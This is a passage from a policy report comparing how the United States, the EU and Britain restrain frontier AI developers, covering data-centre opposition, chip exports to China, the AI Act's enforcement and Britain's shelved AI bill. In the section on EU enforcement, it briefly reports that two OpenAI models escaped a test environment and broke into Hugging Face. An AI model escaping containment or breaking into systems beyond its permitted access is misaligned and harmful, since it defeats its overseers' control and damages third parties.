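In the NBC poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a major or crucial influence on their vote for Congress, while AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in the Blue Rose survey. Both results can be right, because the NBC question combined AI with data centres, and a voter can call many issues a major factor without ranking any of them first. Neither result shows that most people who voted against a data centre wanted frontier models to require a licence.

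The reasons for opposition also affect how long it will last. If residents object mainly to higher bills, a company can offer to pay for its own power supply and lower their taxes. Clarksville's bond measures included an agreement on payments in place of taxes. A developer can't address fear of uncontrollable AI this way. Opposition based on bills may therefore shrink once towns negotiate better terms, which would give governments less reason to resist the industry.

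### Whether a limit on building restrains a developer

Most limits on building are binding, and some are strict, but they are not restraint of AI developers because they don't restrict how models are developed or released. A ban in Granville, Ohio, limits where a company may put its computers, but the company can train the same model elsewhere and release it without an audit. Hinojosa proposes requiring union labour, an end to secrecy agreements and subsidies, proof that households won't pay more, and a say for communities, but none of these conditions concerns what a model can do. Hochul's office likewise justified New York's pause as protection for electricity customers and the environment (WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*).

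However, if enough places refuse data centres, computing power could become scarce enough to slow AI development. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. If all of these states stopped construction for a year and developers moved two-thirds of the affected projects to other states or countries, about 15% of planned capacity would be delayed. The two-thirds figure is hypothetical, and the real effect could be much smaller because many restrictions spare projects already under way.

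States have delayed projects so far, but unevenly. New York halted $10 billion of projects. Texas suspended 17 construction approvals after campaigners found that an automated system had issued permits despite Governor Abbott's order. One of the first permits after the pause was for a gas plant to serve a proposed $24 billion SpaceX data centre.

Scarce computing power would also be a blunt safety measure. Developers could respond by serving fewer customers and keeping their chips for training. Companies that already own data centres would gain an advantage over newcomers, much as George Stigler's theory of regulation predicts. Researchers would have to pay more for the computing power they need to test models for dangers.

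One proposal does connect data centre construction to safety. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose a federal moratorium on new AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, presents the moratorium as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". It would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly ended it, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June.

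This bill uses the industry's need for construction as leverage, because companies that now benefit from the absence of a federal law would want Congress to pass one. It would come closer to state restraint than the local bans because developers couldn't avoid it by moving to another state. But they could still train and release models with the computers they already have. The bill also faces the same 60-vote rule and possible presidential veto as other federal bills, which the Ohio towns did not have to overcome.

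### Falling share prices

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). After another fall on 4 December, Xinhua put the Nasdaq at 24,187, only 0.5% below its 5 November level.

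Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) lists several explanations investors gave for the fall in technology shares: worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data-centre construction. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) connects a $2.5 trillion technology sell-off in the days after the vote to the change in Congress.

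The election probably contributed to the fall in share prices, but it can't explain all of it. The figures imply that the Nasdaq was already about 7% below its record before trading began on 5 November, and chip shares had fallen by more than 10% in October. Some investors may have anticipated the result. Others had reason to worry whoever won, because companies had promised trillions of dollars for projects that had not yet earned back their cost.

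Fred Block's theory of business confidence predicts that investors will sell when politics becomes less friendly, and that officials will then retreat. The sell-off fits the theory to the extent that investors sold because voters had turned against data centres. Abbott lifted his pause eight days after the sell-off, but this is weak evidence for the theory because his opponent had predicted it long before share prices fell. Hinojosa's friendlier words to business fit the theory better, although she might have said the same in a rising market.

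The direct damage to the economy was modest. Knightley assumes that households cut spending by 1.5 cents for each dollar of lost wealth. At that rate, a $2.5 trillion loss would reduce consumption by about $38 billion a year, or 0.1% of GDP. This estimate is too high if foreigners owned some of the shares. A larger danger is that lower share prices could make it harder for companies to pay for new data centres.

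### What a slump would do to regulation

A deep slump in AI investment could make regulation either easier or harder. If companies had already cancelled projects that a rule would have deterred, the rule would reduce investment by less. A slump could also make the industry's promises of future prosperity less convincing and leave its donors with less to spend. But a rule that deters a given amount of investment removes that much spending whether or not the industry is growing, and officials may fear that loss more in a weak economy.

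If AI share prices collapsed, officials might instead protect the industry to save jobs and lenders. Their response would depend largely on who bore the losses. When internet shares collapsed between 2000 and 2002, the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value, and the government let many internet companies fail. In 2008 the losses threatened banks, and Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system. AI companies are relying more on debt and long leases, so a future collapse could resemble 2008 more than the internet crash.

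The bank rescue also shows that a government can support an industry and later regulate it. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad set of new financial rules, less than two years after approving the rescue money. By then the danger to the economy had passed and voters were angry about the cost of the rescue.

Evidence from the boom years is mixed on whether the government would rescue AI developers. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure, with taxpayers covering some of the losses if borrowers failed to pay. She soon withdrew the remark, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" because other developers would take the place of one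 that failed. But OpenAI had asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. And in August 2025 the government had taken a stake of about 10% in Intel, a struggling American chipmaker that it considered important to national security.

Sacks's argument works for the failure of a single company but not for a collapse of the whole industry. If the industry collapsed, the officials who believe most strongly in a race with China would have a reason to support it, whatever they had said about bailouts during a boom.

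The autumn of 2026 does not settle the question, because share prices fell while most of the planned construction was still going ahead. On 3 December, with the Nasdaq well below its peak, the White House announced deadlines for the outside auditors that six AI companies had agreed to hire. It had therefore not dropped these measures to calm investors, but they were voluntary and placed little burden on the companies. A stronger test would come if developers had to ask for public loans or guarantees. The government could then demand audits or limits on release as a condition of support, and a developer close to bankruptcy could not easily threaten to invest elsewhere.

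## Is rivalry with China a cause or a justification? The test of chip exports

AI chip exports show how much rivalry with China matters to American officials when it conflicts with a company's profits. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train advanced AI models. Selling them to China earns Nvidia money but helps Chinese developers compete with American ones.

If rivalry drives policy, the government should keep advanced chips out of China even when Nvidia loses billions of dollars. If officials mainly use rivalry to justify sparing the industry from rules, they should let Nvidia sell while warning that safety rules would help China win. A sale could fit either explanation, because the Trump administration argues that selling some chips helps the United States stay ahead, so the terms and timing of each decision are better evidence.

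### From a ban to a share of the revenue

American export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The weaker H20 does 148 trillion and scores about 2,400.

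On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began to require licences, which it would normally refuse, for exports to China of chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and also exchanged data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chips and sold the modified versions to China, where DeepSeek later trained a leading model on about 2,000 of them. On 17 October 2023 the administration ended those sales by dropping the connection-speed test, so that chips with slower connections also needed licences. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. The controls cost an American company sales for the sake of security, as the rivalry explanation predicts, although each version of the controls left Nvidia some chips it could sell to China.

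A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule". It would have capped chip exports to most countries, partly to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through those countries, and required licences to export the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply, and argued that it burdened companies and insulted friendly countries.

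In April 2025 the same administration had stopped sales of the H20 to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, the company announced that sales could resume. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such chips in China. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 ban as leverage in trade talks with China, which was restricting exports of rare-earth magnets that American factories need.

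The April ban hurt Nvidia, as the rivalry explanation predicts. Industry influence fits the reversal better than rivalry does, but so does a trade bargain in which the government cared most about getting magnets. The revenue share is hard to explain on security grounds, because paying the US Treasury doesn't make a chip less useful to a Chinese developer.

### The H200 and the order against state AI laws

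On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD a similar chip, in exchange for 25% of the revenue, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Three days later he signed the order against state AI laws. The order said the United States was in a race with its adversaries. In the same week, he used the race to argue against state safety rules and gave China, the main rival, access to chips more than six times as powerful as the H20.

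*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January. Officials would judge export applications for chips scoring below 21,000 case by case instead of starting from a presumption of refusal. The new limit was more than four times the score at which controls began in 2023.

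The rule also contained real restrictions. An exporter had to certify that its sales to China would not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. It could ship China no more than half as many units of a product as it shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer had to screen anyone using the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory had to test each shipment before it left the United States.

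The testing requirement may also have helped the government collect its share. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that a tariff on chips of the same performance was introduced alongside the rule. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can tax a chip made in Taiwan when it enters the country for testing.

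### Who lobbied on which side

Chip makers and frontier developers often want opposite things from export policy, because a Chinese developer is a customer for Nvidia but a competitor to Anthropic and OpenAI. American cloud companies also compete with Chinese buyers for scarce chips.

| Decision | Wanted tighter controls | Wanted looser controls |
|---|---|---|
| Controls of 2022 and 2023 | Biden's security officials | Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm and their trade association |
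| Diffusion rule, withdrawn May 2025 | Anthropic | Nvidia and Oracle; Microsoft wanted higher limits for friendly countries |
| H20 sales, July 2025 | 20 security specialists and former officials, in a joint letter | Nvidia |
| GAIN AI Act, late 2025 | Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft | Nvidia and the White House |
| H200 sales, December 2025 | Senators from both parties, Anthropic | Nvidia |
| Three bills in the 2026 defence package | Senators from both parties | Nvidia, AMD, their trade groups, and the Dutch and Chinese governments |

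The GAIN AI Act would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but the House did not, and negotiators left it out of the final law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks, the Republican who wrote the act, later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Huang said he did not recall the comment that Banks attributed to him. The defeat fits the blocking power explanation well, though Nvidia also had White House support.

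Frontier developers have not all taken the same position on chip exports. Anthropic has consistently asked for tighter controls, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. OpenAI and Google belong to the Information Technology Industry Council, the trade group that led opposition to the 2026 bills, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Nvidia and AMD are also members, so membership does not prove that OpenAI or Google pushed for that position.

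### Would sales keep China dependent?

The administration's main defence is that sales make China rely on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to it. Programmers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, and each chip Nvidia sells could take revenue from a Chinese maker such as Huawei, which would then have less to spend on improving its own. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

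Huang made the same case to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He testified that "America must win the global AI competition" and that the country is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. Huang therefore argued for sales by citing the same race that Amodei cited against them.

The specialists who wrote to Lutnick in July 2025 replied that even the H20 would speed up China's most advanced AI work, because its fast memory makes it good at running models. They and other critics also doubt that China will stay dependent on American chips, since Beijing wants its own chip industry regardless of what Washington allows companies to sell.

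Much of the dispute depends on whether an imported chip replaces a Chinese one or adds to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese companies want two million advanced chips a year and domestic factories can make one million. Importing 500,000 then increases China's computing power by half and takes no customers from Huawei. If the companies wanted only 1.2 million, 300,000 of the imports would replace Chinese chips, and the administration's argument would be much stronger. While China is short of chips, imports mostly add to its computing power.

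China's behaviour gives some support to both sides. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, January 2026) noted that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had described China as "rejecting" the H200. Beijing would have little reason to keep out a useful chip unless it feared that imports would weaken its own industry, as the administration's theory implies. But a policy of making China dependent on American chips can't work if China refuses to become dependent on them.

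### How many chips the government approved

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of normally confidential licence data. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, found that officials had approved 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as having alleged links to the Chinese military.

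Chris McGuire, a former US official who specialises in technology competition with China, calculated that more than 30% of the chips had gone to listed companies. He questioned whether the Commerce Department had done "any serious national security review". His percentage is right for the chips approved, but far fewer arrived than were approved. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "very few" shipments, and Reuters later reported that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each.

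Chinese limits were one reason. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China was approving deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent case by case, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

The difference between the number of chips approved and the number delivered matters a great deal for the race. If all the approved chips matched the H200 and ran at 40% of their top speed, they could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state safety laws, in just over three days. A company with 10,000 of these chips would need nearly ten months to do the same.

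Because few chips have been delivered, the policy has probably done little so far to narrow the American lead. But the approvals are better evidence of what the administration was willing to risk, because it could not count on Beijing to refuse the chips. An official who believed that any help to China was intolerable would not have approved the sales, though one who wanted to keep China dependent on American technology might have. Even with that aim, approving so many chips for companies on the Pentagon's own list is difficult to defend.

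### The export provisions of the 2026 defence bill

Congress has been stricter than the president on chip exports. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a bill to track advanced chips. In July senators advanced three export measures for inclusion in their version of the annual defence bill. Chow (2026) reported China's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The House version lacked these measures, so they could become law only if House leaders accepted them.

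- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote use of such chips by Chinese companies and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sold abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied countries would have 150 days to match the American rules.

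In September, the Information Technology Industry Council and other trade groups urged congressional leaders to leave out the tracking bill, arguing that it would reinforce the perception that American products are untrustworthy. Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies also lobbied the White House to remove or soften the export provisions. In the opinion piece *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) argued that Congress should pass the defence bill without measures that could harm the chip industry.

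A scandal then made chip exports front-page news. Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with a business executive whom American authorities suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November after Trump assured its board that he posed no security risk. The executive had worked for Megaspeed, a Singapore company facing questions over whether it diverted chips to China. Huang denied giving her confidential information, and a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia.

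The administration tightened some controls as the pressure grew. Four days after Huang resigned, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) welcomed the rule. A White House spokesperson told Mollman and Feldman (*Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026) that the administration had been "very consistent" in keeping the most advanced chips from Chinese shell companies. Trump never allowed Blackwell sales to China, but the H200 decision was a clear change of policy.

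On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal says his was the last approval needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed. This fits well with Pepper Culpepper's theory that business loses influence when voters pay attention. The 42 to 0 vote shows that most of the support already existed, and the scandal made it harder for Scott to hold out.

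At that day's hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install Nvidia's tracking software. Its trade group had argued in September that compulsory tracking would damage trust in American products, so the burden seems to have been lighter than the lobbying suggested.

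By 7 December Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought Trump would have to sign the bill because he wanted the military funding.

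Public opinion also favours controls. Banks said that over 60% of Americans opposed sending China the best chips. The survey he cited, described in IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), found that 57% supported strict limits on such sales and 36% opposed the limits. In answer to a broader question, 64% said chip trade policy should give priority to preventing a Chinese military advantage.

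### Which version of the rivalry explanation survives

The Trump administration's record on chip exports weakens the claim that it rejects safety rules because it can't accept losing any ground to China. An audit or incident report would take American developers almost no time, while 879,000 advanced chips could have given Chinese developers a great deal of computing power. The administration accepted the larger risk when it came with revenue and perhaps a trade bargain. Its argument about racing China therefore looks at least partly like a justification for opposing rules that officials disliked for other reasons.

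Nvidia does not control the policy either. It lost H20 sales for several months, had to give up a quarter of its H200 revenue in China and could not sell Blackwell chips there. A weaker version of the rivalry explanation therefore remains plausible even for the administration. Officials may sincerely want to stay ahead of China and believe that selling it older chips serves that goal, but underestimate how much those chips help Chinese developers.

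The explanation fits Congress better. Members of both parties supported chip export controls even though the world's largest chip designer and, for a time, the White House opposed them. But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who wants to cut American AI ties with China, also wants safety rules. In 2025 he proposed that developers submit advanced models for federal testing before release.

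## Do the explanations hold in the European Union and Britain?

Unlike the United States, the European Union and Britain have no super PACs. AI investment also adds much less to their growth than to American growth, where it accounts for perhaps a third. If restraint weakened in the EU and Britain too, election money and a data-centre boom can't be necessary causes. Either something else weakened it, or the explanations based on money and investment hold in a broader form. Britain is also a useful test of the rival view that American institutions are to blame, because a British government with a solid majority can pass almost any law it wants.

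### What the AI Act requires

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Most of the act concerns uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The chapter that restrains frontier developers is a separate one on general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, give technical information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangers, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but does not need a licence. The act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

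These duties nearly disappeared before the act became law. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules on such models with codes of conduct. France wanted to protect Mistral, a young Paris developer whose advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. The three governments mostly failed, and President Emmanuel Macron complained afterwards that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. Their opposition did not require election money, because France had a promising company of its own, advised by someone who had served in government.

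### The campaign for a delay

Technology companies and their associations spend about €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups critical of corporate influence, calculated these totals from the EU's lobbying register in October 2025. They counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament. Meta spent the most, about €10 million, but it spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in the United States. Companies report these figures themselves, and the totals include lobbying on issues other than AI, such as app stores.

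The lobbyists could cite support from Mario Draghi, a respected former head of the European Central Bank. He argued in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024) that Europe was falling behind the United States mainly because of its weak technology sector, and called for €750 billion to €800 billion of extra investment a year. He noted that about 70% of foundation models (large models that other products build on) since 2017 had come from the United States, and criticised the number of overlapping EU rules on technology. The report appeared two months before Donald Trump won re-election, so Europeans had begun to doubt their own rules before he could put pressure on them.

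In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules on both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, refused, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. That September, Draghi recommended pausing the next high-risk rules but said that the rules already in force had caused no major complications.

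### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission gave way on the high-risk rules, proposing to postpone them in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the final version delays most of these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

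The final version was weaker in some ways but stricter in others. Companies with generative AI systems already on the market must add machine-readable marks to AI-made content by 2 December 2026, two months earlier than the Commission had proposed. Legislators also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

There were practical reasons for the delay. The European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had reportedly told the Commission which authority would be the contact point for supervision, although the deadline was August 2025. A government that wanted strict rules might also have postponed them for these reasons.

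The Omnibus left the main duties on frontier models on schedule. This fits poorly with Mancur Olson's theory, which predicts that a few large companies with a lot at stake will do better than thousands of scattered ones. Here the scattered companies got the delay. They included banks, manufacturers and employers in every member state, while most frontier developers are American. European politicians may have listened more to European companies.

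The developers also had less to object to. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Commission's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the duties on general-purpose models, but Meta refused.

Blocking power helps explain why the model rules survived. Opponents of AI rules in Washington only have to stop a bill, but in Brussels the law already existed, so its opponents had to pass a new one. That required a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 15 governments representing 65% of the EU's population.

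### Trade threats from Washington

The Trump administration objected to European technology rules from the start. In January 2025 Trump called the EU's fines on technology companies "a form of taxation", and the next month Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" in a speech in Paris, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. The same day as the speech, the European Commission dropped a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, denied that American pressure was the reason.

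Most of the threats concerned digital taxes and the EU's competition and content rules, but some were broad enough to include AI. In April 2025 American diplomats wrote to the Commission to oppose its code of practice. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. On 24 November, five days after the Omnibus proposal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European ministers that lower tariffs on steel and aluminium depended on changes to the EU's digital rules.

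Trade gives Washington far more leverage than lobbying budgets give companies. The EU exported goods worth about €530 billion to the United States in 2024. If trade stayed the same, each extra percentage point of tariff would cost about €5.3 billion a year, or 35 times what the technology industry spends on lobbying in Brussels.

Even so, the Commission published the code in July 2025 and kept the date for enforcing the model rules, the part of the act that mattered most to American frontier developers. The threats may have made it more willing to delay the high-risk rules, but Draghi and many European companies wanted that delay anyway.

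### Strong powers, few inspectors

The EU strengthened its restraint of frontier developers on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office can also demand documents and order a company to fix or withdraw a model. A company with €100 billion in turnover could be fined €3 billion, about a thousand times the highest penalty in the New York and Illinois laws.

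The United States has no standing federal equivalent, either of these powers or of the duties to assess severe risks and report incidents.

The AI Office has started with its mildest power, requesting information. It sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also has channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

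Its capacity is small. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. It is also debatable whether the duty covers a company's own tests.

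Virkkunen said in the autumn that the EU would keep enforcing its rules despite American resistance (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Uuk also reports criticism inside Europe that enforcement is too slow and short of resources. A developer might reasonably doubt that 36 people could examine every major model in time, and fines will deter less if companies don't expect the office to catch violations.

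### Britain's missing bill

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). It then won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for legislation, was already more cautious, saying that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

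The planned bill would have made companies submit their models for testing by Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers planned to publish it before Christmas 2024 but delayed it until at least summer 2025. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* cites three Labour sources for the delay and reports that ministers did not want to discourage investment, especially by American companies. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributes the delay to fear of a backlash from the Trump administration. Tech Monitor reported that in June 2025 ministers postponed the bill again, by at least a year, to prepare a broader one that would also cover copyright. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not mention an AI bill.

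In February 2025, while ministers were delaying the bill, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which sixty national governments, including China's, had signed. A British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security, the Law Gazette reported. The declaration was vague, and refusing to sign it changed no rules. But the complaint is less convincing because the government was postponing more concrete rules of its own. *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, an analysis from Queen Mary University of London, notes that commentators linked the change of direction to Britain's hope of avoiding American tariffs.

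In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, Britain and the United States signed a Tech Prosperity Deal, and American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain, including £22 billion from Microsoft. Spread over four years, this would be almost £8 billion a year, or about 0.25% of British GDP. That is far too little to make the British economy depend on AI investment as the American economy might.

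The British case therefore supports a broader version of the explanation from economic dependence. Ministers had begun to delay the bill months before the companies made these promises, so they seem to have been hoping to attract investment rather than fearing they would lose it. Charles Lindblom's argument that governments must offer inducements to business covers both motives. The EU also hopes for more investment than it has under way. Its InvestAI initiative aims to raise €200 billion in total, roughly what Amazon alone planned to spend in 2026.

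Britain's leniency toward American companies did not win lasting goodwill from the US government. In December 2025 the United States suspended work on the Tech Prosperity Deal, partly because it objected to Britain's tax on digital services.

### Could Britain lose access to the models?

By the autumn of 2026, British leaders were warning about AI more loudly than most American ones. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that year, said on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI systems and that countries should urgently agree on this principle (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The head of the intelligence service MI6 wanted it to become normal to test AI systems before release. A belief that AI is harmless therefore can't explain why the government has not legislated.

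The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a different reason at the Labour Party conference in September. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he argued that Britain had already "effectively banned" superintelligence because it lacked the power and data centres to build it and its copyright law was an obstacle. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on their work without permission, but the law does not ban training. A British ban on training also would not keep out a model trained in Texas.

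MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee disagreed with the government on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any legal power to examine models, require incident reports or halt a release. AISI tests models only with the companies' agreement.

On 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He said that a country that took such a step might lose access to the most advanced models, and that no country could do it alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access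 to American models if a new regulator were created.

The fear that regulation would drive AI companies away from Britain has some basis. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a company would lose less by avoiding it. Companies have sometimes kept AI products from Europeans, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept selling their main models in the EU under the AI Act. To use invented figures, a developer earning $600 million a year in Britain would have little reason to leave over an audit law that cost it $20 million. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, makes a similar point when he says Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

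AISI's early access to models is more fragile than ordinary sales because companies earn nothing from it directly. Britain's friendly approach has not made that access secure. When Washington restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, British users lost them even though Britain had no AI law to object to. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in October that ministers had been working with developers and the American government "to retain access" for AISI. A legal right to test models before their British release would not depend on goodwill, though companies could respond by delaying that release.

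As of early December there is no draft of the frontier AI bill, and the government opposes its central idea, compulsory testing. The nearest substitute is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as hospitals and water supplies. Ministers introduced the amendment on 19 October to learn more about how AI-related cyber incidents happen, and will leave the details to later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Narayan has also promised to "legislate wherever necessary", in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), but has not proposed a condition on releasing a model. He told developers not to release systems they could not control, but they are not required to comply.

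Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical specialists but no legal powers, while the EU has strong powers but only 36 people to evaluate models.

### The factors side by side

| | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election money | Super PACs with no spending limit | No super PACs | No super PACs; legal limits on campaign spending |
| Lobbying | Meta alone spent about $26 million in 2025 | Technology industry spends about €151 million a year | No comparable total, because companies' own lobbyists need not register |
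| Dependence on AI investment | High | Low, but governments want more | Low, but the government wants more |
| Fear of falling behind | Losing the lead to China | Falling further behind the United States and China | Losing American models and investment |
| US pressure | Federal pressure on states | Open trade threats | Fear of a backlash and tariffs |
| Outcome for frontier developers | Federal reporting duty ended; three states passed mild laws | Binding duties, enforceable since August 2026 | Promised bill never introduced |

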